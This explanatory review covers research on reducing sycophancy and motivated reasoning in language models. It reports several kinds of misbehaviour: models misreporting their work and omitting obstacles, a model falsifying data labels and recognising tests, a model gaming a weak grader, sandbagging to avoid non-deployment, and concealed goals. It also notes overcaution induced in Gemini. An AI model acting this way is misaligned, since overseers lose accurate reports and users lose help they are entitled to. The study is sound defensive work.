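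The evidence on overstated confidence comes from coding work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had each model write the next turn, and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Low-severity misbehaviour includes overstating confidence and claiming more success than the work achieved. The monitor flagged misbehaviour at severity 1 or 2 in 19.46% of tasks with Sol and 13.62% with Astra, and the categories that declined included deception and concealed uncertainty. These rates cover all kinds of minor misbehaviour, so they don't measure calibration.

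Newer models are not always more honest about their work. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards.

Anthropic's headline results cover many kinds of behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released on 22 September, had the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) rates Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5 on user wellbeing and on bias and integrity, and as slightly more even-handed on political prompts. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's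 claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, did as well as or better than recent versions on most alignment measures. A model could improve on such overall results without becoming any less likely to give up a correct answer when a user objects, and they cannot show whether Claude is more or less sycophantic than GPT-6 Astra.

### Outside checks and unpublished training

Outside testers have examined some of these models, but mostly for other traits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. This result agrees with OpenAI's finding that Astra is the more honest of the two. But Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence, because the testing time was short and Astra's reasoning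 often included statements that it might be in a test (in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting). A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users.

The Meta study of user profiles is more closely related to sycophancy. It provides an outside measurement of an Anthropic model, but it tested Claude 4.6 Opus, which is older than Opus 5.5. It measures how much a user profile changes the model's behaviour, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts an overall audit score.

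OpenAI says much less about training Astra than about testing it. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* reports similar methods for the smaller models in the family. These descriptions do not specify whether GPT-5's sycophancy score is still one of the rewards, how much weight it has, or what reward the model receives for abstaining on a factual question.

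On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, had begun evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. To find out what made GPT-4o sycophantic, such assessors would also need to compare versions of a model trained with and without each reward signal.

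## Training models to keep their answers under social pressure

OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 relies on a grader to decide which replies are too agreeable. A developer doesn't need a grader for questions the model can already answer. The developer can take the model's reply to the plain question and train the model to give the same reply when a user pushes for a different one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five Google models. A later method, reward decomposition, gives separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following evidence. The main worry about all such training is that a model taught to disregard users' opinions may also disregard a user who is right.

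### One training pair

Suppose a model is asked "What is 2 + 2?", with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, and picks B. The developer saves this reply and writes a second prompt, in which the user says they like answer A and then asks the same question. Fine-tuning makes the saved reply more likely after the second prompt. Irpan and colleagues call the first prompt "clean" and the second "wrapped".

This version, which matches outputs, is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model writes its own targets, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The model's mistakes also carry over. If it had picked 5 on its own, BCT would have taught it to keep picking 5.

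### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which makes the model process the wrapped prompt as it would the clean one. At each layer of the network, every token has a list of numbers, its activations. ACT minimises the average squared distance between the two sets:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l,t}\big\|h_{l,t}(\text{wrapped})-h^{\text{start}}_{l,t}(\text{clean})\big\|^2$$

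The sum runs over layers l and token positions t in the prompt, so the loss does not involve a reply. N is the number of terms. The clean activations come from the starting model and stay fixed. ACT compares only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. In the example, those tokens are the whole question.

Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations would help. They copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read wrapped questions from MMLU, a set of four-option examination questions. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. That is about as high as it could go, because the model gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong and, if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, would pick any particular one 13% of the time even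 without a suggestion. Copying at a single layer raised the share only to 65%.

### Why old targets go stale

Developers often reuse fine-tuning replies written by people or by an older model. These replies teach outdated rules if the developers have since changed how the model should respond. They also teach weaker answers if the older model was less capable. Irpan and colleagues call the first problem specification staleness and the second capability staleness. BCT avoids both by having the current model write new target replies just before training.

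They also fine-tuned each model on replies that GPT-3.5 had written for an earlier study, to measure the effect on capability. In another comparison, they used DPO, with the model's reply to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its reply to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one.

### Results on MMLU

The training questions came from three sets of science and reasoning problems other than MMLU. The researchers then tested each model on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion inserted, and again on the unmodified questions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, and the second is its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

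| Model | Untrained | Stale targets | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
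| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the four Gemma models, BCT raised sycophancy avoidance by 10 to 13 points without lowering accuracy. ACT did about as well but lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2.4 points. The gains were much smaller on Gemini, the strongest model. BCT raised its avoidance by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2, while ACT made no clear difference to sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5. Gemini had less room to improve, but by the same calculation as before it could have reached about 97%, so BCT closed less than a third of the gap. The researchers ran Gemini with its reasoning mode off, so the effect on a model that reasons before answering is unknown.

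DPO was the least predictable method. It worked best on Gemma 2 2B but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic than before training.

GPT-3.5's replies lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is strong evidence against reusing old targets without checking them. The older model's weakness is less clearly the cause, because Gemma 2 2B also lost 8 points despite being hardly more capable than GPT-3.5. Imitating a different model's way of answering may do harm too. In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to answer harmful requests), the old targets came from the previous generation of Google's own models and were sometimes better than fresh ones.

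ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. The distance between Gemma 3 4B's activations on clean and wrapped prompts grew during BCT training, and ACT hardly lowered the loss that BCT minimises.

### Two earlier methods

Irpan and colleagues trace consistency training to an older technique that trains a model to make the same prediction for an example and an altered copy of it. An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), tried a different remedy for sycophancy. The researchers turned labelled datasets into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They paired each claim with an invented user who agreed or disagreed at random, so that the user's opinion carried no information about the truth, and trained the model to judge the claim correctly.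 They removed claims that the model misjudged when it saw no opinion, reasoning that it can't learn to put the truth above the user's opinion if it can't identify the truth.

After this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' views 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. The larger models also rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, even when a supposed mathematics professor endorsed them. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum.

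*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced BCT to stop GPT-3.5 from writing plausible reasoning for whatever answer the prompt hinted at. The paper measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it that way. When the push was a user's suggestion, BCT cut this excess from 23 percentage points to 3. Training the model instead on plain questions and its own replies to them cut the excess only to 16, so most of the effect came from pairing those replies with prompts that hinted at an answer.

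The training also reduced eight biases it had not covered, from 43% to 27% on average. For example, after a user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time, down from 50%. The reduction was much smaller when the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer (from 67% to 59%).

### Consistency in a model that is already sycophantic

Consistency training depends on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that if the model doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, on open models that they had first trained to misbehave. They made some models sycophantic by training them on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems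 and the model confirmed them. These models then confirmed wrong answers too.

All seven methods made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, 12% to 42% of training runs reduced it, whereas most runs reduced reward hacking. The result suggests caution about applying consistency training to a model with a strong tendency to agree, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Africa and Mani prove under what conditions selecting among a model's own samples will amplify bad behaviour, but their proof does not cover BCT or ACT, whose targets come from prompts that contain no opinion to agree with.

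*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on five ordinary open models. The study matched other parts of the network's internal state. Matching attention, the weights that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, left about 2% of the original bias on unfamiliar sycophancy tests and did substantially better than BCT. On MMLU with inserted suggestions, ACT did best, leaving 3%.

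### Separating pressure from evidence

A model can ignore a user's opinion and still do badly if it also ignores the evidence in front of it. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, therefore define two requirements. Let Q be a question, C a passage of evidence for one answer, C′ a passage for the opposite answer, and P a statement that applies pressure, such as a Nobel laureate's insistence on the first answer. The model's distribution over replies, π, should satisfy

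$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid C,Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)\neq\pi(\cdot\mid P,C',Q)$$

The equation on the left defines pressure independence, which means that adding pressure must not change the replies. The condition on the right is evidence responsiveness, which requires the replies to change when the evidence is swapped. A model that never changes its replies satisfies the first condition but fails the second.

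The researchers built 800 groups of prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group combines two opposing passages with three levels of pressure, ranging from a student who offers an opinion to a laureate who claims to be certain. The user takes the same side throughout a group, so the passage contradicts the user in half the prompts.

The reward compares each reply, y, with the model's reply to the same evidence without pressure, b. A small separate network estimates the probability that one text entails or contradicts another.

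| Reward term | Value |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − contradiction(b, y) |
| Context fidelity | entailment(b, y) |
| Position consistency, only when the evidence opposes the user | entailment(b, y) − contradiction(b, y) |
| Agreement penalty, subtracted | 1 if y hedges, plus entailment(user's opinion, y) |
| Factual correctness, only in mathematics and physics | entailment(b, y) |

A made-up example shows why the reward needs more than its first two terms, pressure resistance and context fidelity. Suppose the evidence opposes the user on a matter of opinion. A reply that follows the evidence entails b with probability 0.9 and contradicts it with probability 0.05. For a reply that gives in to the user, these probabilities are reversed, and for a vague reply both are 0.1. The first two terms add up to 1.85 for following the evidence, 0.15 for giving in and 1.0 for being vague, so a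 vague reply still gets a fairly high reward. Suppose also that the three replies entail the user's opinion with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0, respectively. Adding position consistency and the agreement penalty at equal weight then changes the totals to 2.65, −1.60 and 0.

The factual correctness term has the same formula as context fidelity, so in practice it only gives fidelity more weight on mathematics and physics. The agreement penalty has a more serious flaw, since it lowers a reply's reward for agreeing with the user even when the evidence supports the user, though the other terms may outweigh the loss.

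### Two training phases and what they achieved

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the replies without pressure, for both passages. GRPO then trains the model on the pressured prompts with the combined reward, sampling four replies to each. In an early run, the replies shrank to short hedges that all received about the same reward, which left GRPO with no training signal. The researchers prevented this with the supervised fine-tuning, a strong constraint to stay close to the starting model, and a rule giving no reward to replies under 60 words.

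The most useful results come from SycophancyEval, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues whose forms of pressure did not appear in training. The table shows rates before and after both phases. "Wrong hint" means the user suggests a wrong answer, and "own work" is how much more positive the model's feedback becomes when the user claims to have written the text.

| Model | Wrong hint | "Are you sure?" | Own work |
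|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% → 55.0% | 0% → 0% | 0.5 → −1.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.1% → 61.2% | 4.7% → 1.2% | 9.3 → 3.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | 80.3% → 64.1% | 6.2% → 1.9% | 11.4 → 4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% → 53.1% | 1.8% → 0.7% | 4.8 → 1.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8% → 58.9% | 3.1% → 0.9% | 7.1 → 2.8 points |

Sycophancy after a wrong hint fell by 16 to 17 points on all five models, but each still gave in more than half the time. Reductions measured on tests of 200 questions would usually vary more than this, so an independent replication would be valuable.

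Mohsin and colleagues removed the reward terms one at a time to see what each does, using only Llama 3.1 8B. Without the pressure resistance term, the drift between replies under low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the position consistency term, the difference between replies to opposing evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and without the agreement penalty, the agreement score rose from 0 to 0.29. Each term therefore mainly affects its own measure, partly because the measures use the same entailment network as the reward and nearly the same formulas.

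These measures are also hard to trust individually. In the paper's main text, a higher context faithfulness score counts as better, but in an appendix it counts as a sign that the model ignores the evidence. When the measure was checked on artificial replies in the appendix, replies that always agreed with the user scored 0.75 and perfectly resistant replies scored almost 0. On factual questions, Llama 3.1's drift under pressure was 0.030 before training, 0.143 after the fine-tuning phase and 0.031 at the end, so GRPO only reversed the increase caused by fine-tuning.

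### Changing only a few neurons

Updating a whole network to fix one behaviour may alter others. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only about 3% of the neurons in certain layers of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and trained a probe to find the features that predict sycophancy. They then traced those features back to individual neurons and froze everything else. As in BCT, the training data paired prompts containing a user's false belief with replies to neutral versions of the same prompts, but Google's Gemini wrote the replies.

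The table shows how often the models chose the sycophantic option on three sets of questions.

| Model and training | Language research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, untrained | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, selected neurons | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 98.6% | 98.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, selected neurons | 83.4% | 60.8% | 86.1% |

O'Brien and colleagues write that the method reduced sycophancy on all three sets, but both models got worse on politics. The 50% scores are ambiguous, because a model whose answers no longer depended on the question would also get them. The paper has no test of ordinary accuracy that could rule this out. For comparison, the researchers tried Wei and colleagues' synthetic data on the same models. It lowered the smaller model's score on language research to 49% but had no effect on the larger model.

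### Whether a trained model still accepts corrections

Resisting users helps only if the model is more often right than they are. Suppose users dispute every answer and supply the correct one whenever the model is wrong. Before training, the model abandons 40% of its right answers and accepts 80% of valid corrections. After training, it abandons 5% and accepts 30%. If the model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, training raises the number it ends with from 64 to 82. If it starts with 40, training lowers that number from 72 to 56.

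Training a model against sycophancy can make it accept fewer valid corrections, but it does not have to. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly, with the user then tentatively suggesting the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on data against sycophancy accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. Models trained with SMART, the paper's own reinforcement learning method, accepted it 64.8% to 79.6% of the time and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

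Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that giving in to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to new information. They attributed the same claims either to the user or to a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the claims were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted the reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

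Opus 5 may just hold its answers more firmly, so the researchers also compared each model with itself. Instructions against sycophancy reduced deference to both users and reliable sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the leading models and 0.90 in open models, where the researchers also tried adjusting activations directly. These remedies involve no training, so BCT or a decomposed reward might do better. But when the researchers set a small number of weights that support sycophancy to zero, the model also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. O'Brien and colleagues did not test for this side effect after neuron-level fine-tuning, and this result is a reason to do so.

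The evidence on consistency training is indirect. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right and the model had no reason to treat a suggestion as a sign of error. After training, their model followed instructions as well as before, but its accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Irpan and colleagues adopted this set-up but describe the user in their training pairs as preferring an incorrect answer. If the user's preferred answer was always incorrect, a model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests and still do well on their MMLU test, where every suggestion was wrong. They did not test correct suggestions, and they acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much. In their jailbreak experiments, BCT made Gemini overcautious. On one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the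 share it answered fell from 98% to 73%.

Reward decomposition addresses the objection more directly, because in half its training prompts the model must follow evidence that contradicts the user. But the evidence always comes in a separate passage, and Mohsin and colleagues did not test a user who corrects the model's mistake and explains why. Pressure independence also requires the model to ignore a doctor's opinion on a medical question unless she gives her reasons, even though her expertise makes her more likely to be right. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues treat a source's reliability as evidence, and by that standard perfect pressure independence would be a fault.

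Fine-tuning on dialogues might keep models more open to correction. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) trains models on simulated conversations that include reasoning rejecting the user's misleading claim, and reports that the models still respond to valid corrections. Other researchers train agents in dialogue with each other to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when replies are cut short, but not when the model can reason at length, in which case self-correction is the larger effect. Tests that allow only a brief answer may therefore exaggerate the trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes. The paper recommends reporting how often models correct their mistakes as well as how often they give in. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) offers a benchmark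 suited to this. In it, the user and the supplied information support different answers to the same question, so a model that keeps its own answer scores differently from one that follows the evidence.

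## Motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning

In the experiments on social pressure, the pressure is in the prompt, so a researcher can delete it and see how the model answers without it. Reinforcement learning can leave a model with a bias that no edit to the user's message removes. For example, a model rewarded in training for cautious advice may keep giving it when the developer's instructions later ask for bold advice, and explain at length why it counts as bold. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately produced this behaviour in a small open model. Later that year, OpenAI described a way to train a model to report its own failings honestly. This may help expose motivated reasoning, but there is hardly any evidence that it reduces it.

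### Accuracy goals and directional goals

In 1990, the psychologist Ziva Kunda set out an influential account of motivated reasoning in people. She distinguished accuracy goals, where someone tries to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where someone tries to reach a particular conclusion and weighs the evidence to suit it. For example, a voter might back a policy because her party proposed it, and then find the arguments for it unusually strong.

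The counterpart of a directional goal in a language model is a tendency to favour one conclusion regardless of the arguments. In sycophancy, the favoured conclusion depends on the current user's opinion, so a user with the opposite opinion would reverse it. In Howe and Carroll's experiments, the tendency comes from past rewards, so it remains even when the user has no opinion.

Prompts that motivate people to reach a particular conclusion do not reliably have the same effect on language models. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models from five families. In one of the original studies, participants read about an American energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation afterwards, which pushed their opinions towards their party's position. Others expected to justify their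 opinion, which was meant to encourage accuracy.

The researchers gave the models the same texts and questions as the people, then used Kendall's tau to compare the two groups' average support across conditions. This correlation is 1 if the models and the people rank every pair of conditions the same way, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Of the 40 combinations of model and study, 18 had no usable result because the model gave too few opinions. Only three of the other 22 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53.

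This is a good reason not to use these models as stand-ins for survey respondents. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can have a directional goal. A chatbot has no party, so the prospect of justifying its party affiliation may give it nothing to defend. Howe and Carroll used training to create the missing motive.

### Training against the later instructions

The study trained a separate version of Llama 3 8B Instruct for each of five tasks. Each version then received a constitution, a list of written principles prescribing the opposite of what training had rewarded.

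| Task | What training rewarded | What the constitution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| Risky | Recommending the safer option | Recommending the riskier option |
| Safe | Recommending the riskier option | Recommending the safer option |
| Now | Recommending the later benefit | Recommending the immediate benefit |
| Later | Recommending the immediate benefit | Recommending the later benefit |

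For every training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses with reasoning. In the last four tasks, a response earned 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For HarmBench, a second copy of Llama rated how far each response complied, from 1 for a complete refusal to 10 for full compliance. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the second copy gave to each. For example, if it gave 60% to a 9 and 40% to a 7, the response earned 8.2. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so training did not directly teach the model to write justifications.

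At intervals during training, the researchers added the constitution to the prompt and had the model reason about a case. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rated the reasoning on a five-point scale from genuine to motivated. In one example from the Later task, the constitution required the model to choose the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate gain. It misread a principle about helpfulness and dismissed another about creating value, saying "I may not even need it in a year".

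Motivated reasoning became more common during training in all five tasks. Howe and Carroll show its frequency in charts but give no percentages in the text, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. They ran each experiment once and report no error bars. They also say they left many other training runs and prompts out of the paper, which makes an independent replication more valuable. A replication would take little compute, since each training run took about a day on four GPUs.

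The Risky and Safe tasks are the most informative pair because motivated reasoning increased whether training had rewarded caution or risk. It therefore can't simply come from a safety-trained model resisting reckless instructions, or from a corrupted model resisting careful ones. HarmBench is less useful for separating motivated reasoning from sycophancy because the user wants the harmful request fulfilled, which is also what training rewarded.

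In the main experiment, the researchers told the model to state what it wanted to do before working through the constitution. This order probably made the effect larger, because it encourages the model to defend a choice it has already made. When the researchers instead told the model simply to follow the constitution rigorously, it complied more often on average, but in most tasks compliance still declined during training and motivated reasoning still increased.

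The justifications can also mislead automated monitors, particularly small ones, into approving answers that break the constitution.

### Testing the labels

These results depend on a language model's ratings of another model's reasoning. One of the paper's two authors checked the ratings by scoring 50 examples by hand, so the check was not independent. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point of each other in 46. The reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.802. Ordinary kappa cannot exceed the share of exact matches, here 54%, so the reported version must give partial credit for near misses. The judge is therefore fairly good at placing an example towards one end of the scale but much less reliable about the exact point.

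The judge's errors could make the measured share of motivated reasoning too low or too high. The judge may be misled by a good justification, as in the example about long-term benefit, which it rated as fully genuine. Such errors would make the measured share too low. But the judge is also shown which option the model chose, and may label reasoning as motivated just because the answer breaks the constitution. Since training makes such answers more common, this error would exaggerate the increase.

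The decline in compliance can be measured without the judge in four of the tasks, because it is known in advance which option is safer or pays off sooner. The judge is needed for the further claim that the model bends its reasoning towards the rewarded answer. An 8-billion-parameter model might instead be bad at applying abstract principles, and reinforcement learning might have made it worse at following instructions in general. The model's mistakes shifted in opposite directions when opposite choices were rewarded, which random mistakes would not do, but a model that had stopped attending to the constitution would also choose whatever training had rewarded.

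A label based on behaviour avoids much of this difficulty. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the options. If a model picked A without a hint and B when the hint pointed to B, they labelled the second response motivated. They labelled the response resistant if the model stayed with A despite the hint, and aligned if the hint pointed to A. The models seldom switched to a third option, as they often would if they were wavering at random, so the hint evidently caused most of the changes.

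They then excluded responses that mentioned the hint and trained probes on the models' internal activations. The probes predicted motivated responses with good accuracy before the model began writing its reasoning, so the hint had at least partly influenced the model before it wrote a justification. They trained other probes to identify which option the hint had named. The accuracy of these probes was high at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and high again near the end. At the end, it exceeded 86% for two of the models, even though the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

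These labels have their own weakness. Some hints took the form of an expert's suggestion, and changing an answer on an expert's advice can be reasonable. The fault is in presenting the new answer as the product of independent reasoning. The influence also comes from the prompt, as in sycophancy, rather than from trained preferences. The same method could be adapted to those preferences by giving a trained model two constitutions that ask for opposite things. If the model recommended the safer option under both, and argued each time that the constitution required it, this would show that the constitution could not have determined the answer, without anyone having to judge how sincere the reasoning sounded.

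### A second output with its own reward

Howe and Carroll warn against penalising motivated reasoning, citing earlier work in which direct pressure on a model's reasoning taught it to disguise bad behaviour rather than stop. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that leaves the main answer unchanged and then asks the model for an honest account of it.

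The model first answers as usual. A system message then requests a "confession", in which the model lists the explicit and implied instructions and constraints its answer should have met and assesses whether the answer met each one. The model also reports any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Ma and colleagues' DCPO similarly applied one reward to a model's answer and another to its stated confidence.

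*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), by Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, with Wu and two other colleagues, explains why it should help to separate the reward for an admission from the reward for the answer. It considers a programming task so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick because it earns more on average. If an admission cancels the reward for the answer, a model that cheats and admits it earns nothing, while one that cheats and covers it up earns half the full reward on average, so training will favour the cover-up too.

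With separate rewards, the trick still earns 0.5 for the answer, and the model keeps this whatever it says next. The confession is a new problem with its own odds. If the confession's judge believes a false account half the time but accepts a true one, backed by evidence, 90% of the time, the honest confession earns 0.9 and the false one 0.5. The judge does not need to be hard to fool. An honest confession pays whenever

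$$P(\text{judge accepts a true admission}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial})$$

This condition is easiest to meet for blatant cheating, because the model can point to the trick and the judge only has to check that. It can fail for subtle faults. If the judge accepts a denial 95% of the time but can follow a complicated admission only 80% of the time, the model gets more reward on average for denying the fault.

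Motivated reasoning is probably among the harder cases. A miscounted sentence is easy to demonstrate, but whether an answer stretched a principle is a matter of interpretation, so an admission may be as hard to verify as the original justification. The separate reward removes the incentive to repeat a rationalisation after the answer, but it does not change the reasoning before the answer or the incentive to rationalise there.

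### What confession training achieved

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions, hallucinating and exploiting a grader. On average across these tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If a quarter of responses had broken the instructions, the model would have failed to confess in about 18% of those cases.

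In another experiment, OpenAI tested the theory more directly by using a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One request was for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted words badly, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge missed more and more failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. The theory predicts this for a fault that is easy to check once pointed out.

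OpenAI attributes most failed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not recognised its mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment but less so about motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A model can faithfully report reasoning that was biased from the start. If it believes its strained reading of a principle is correct, it may honestly report that it complied.

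### Later tests

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to list the behaviour as a failure to meet an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The reports improved, but the model may not have become more honest, because a model that had learned to check its work more thoroughly would also list more failures.

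Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model learned from its prompt that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. A confession of motivated reasoning that left out the motive would be of little use, since the motive is what separates motivated reasoning from an ordinary mistake.

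Barak and colleagues also gave a monitor the confession, the model's reasoning or both, and tested how well the monitor could detect influences on the answer, such as a hint. In many cases the confession was less useful than the reasoning, though it sometimes helped. They point out that confessions are meant to report wrongdoing and that these tests measure something else. To catch motivated reasoning, however, a monitor does need to detect undisclosed influences.

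### Whether an honest channel stays separate

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had less success with a similar idea. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (November 2025), they fine-tuned Claude models to have an "honest-only" mode alongside their usual one. They hoped this mode would share the model's knowledge but not its tendency to lie. The models still sometimes lied in this mode, and training it to be honest also made ordinary replies more honest, so the two modes were never fully separate. The honest-only mode did not clearly do better than plain fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encouraged deception.

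Fine-tuning alone raised the average honesty rate across five test settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The setting closest to motivated reasoning used a model that had learned about fictional biases in reward models from synthetic documents and then learned to exploit most of them. One of these biases favoured recipes with chocolate, and the model had learned to invent other explanations when users asked why it added some. After fine-tuning, the model answered honestly about its goals 36% of the time, compared with 10% with prompting. These models had also been trained specifically to hide their goal, which makes this a harder test than Howe and Carroll's model would be.

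Supervised training to admit simple errors can also lead a model to disclose hidden objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual errors and admit them when asked. Questioning the trained model about hidden objectives then identified them with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the untrained model, which denied having any. However, the trained model only had to disclose instructions written in its prompt, and a preference acquired through rewards is not written anywhere the model can read it.

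Confession training also updates the weights that produce the main answers, so it could change those answers even though the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. This also means the reporter cannot improve the answer or the reasoning behind it.

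### Reducing motivated reasoning itself

These studies measure whether a model truthfully reports what it did or knows, but none shows that the reasoning before an answer becomes less biased. OpenAI says that confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it. Consistency training has made models less likely to reason towards a hinted answer, but only when the bias came from the prompt. A critic trained alongside the model might learn to challenge strained justifications.

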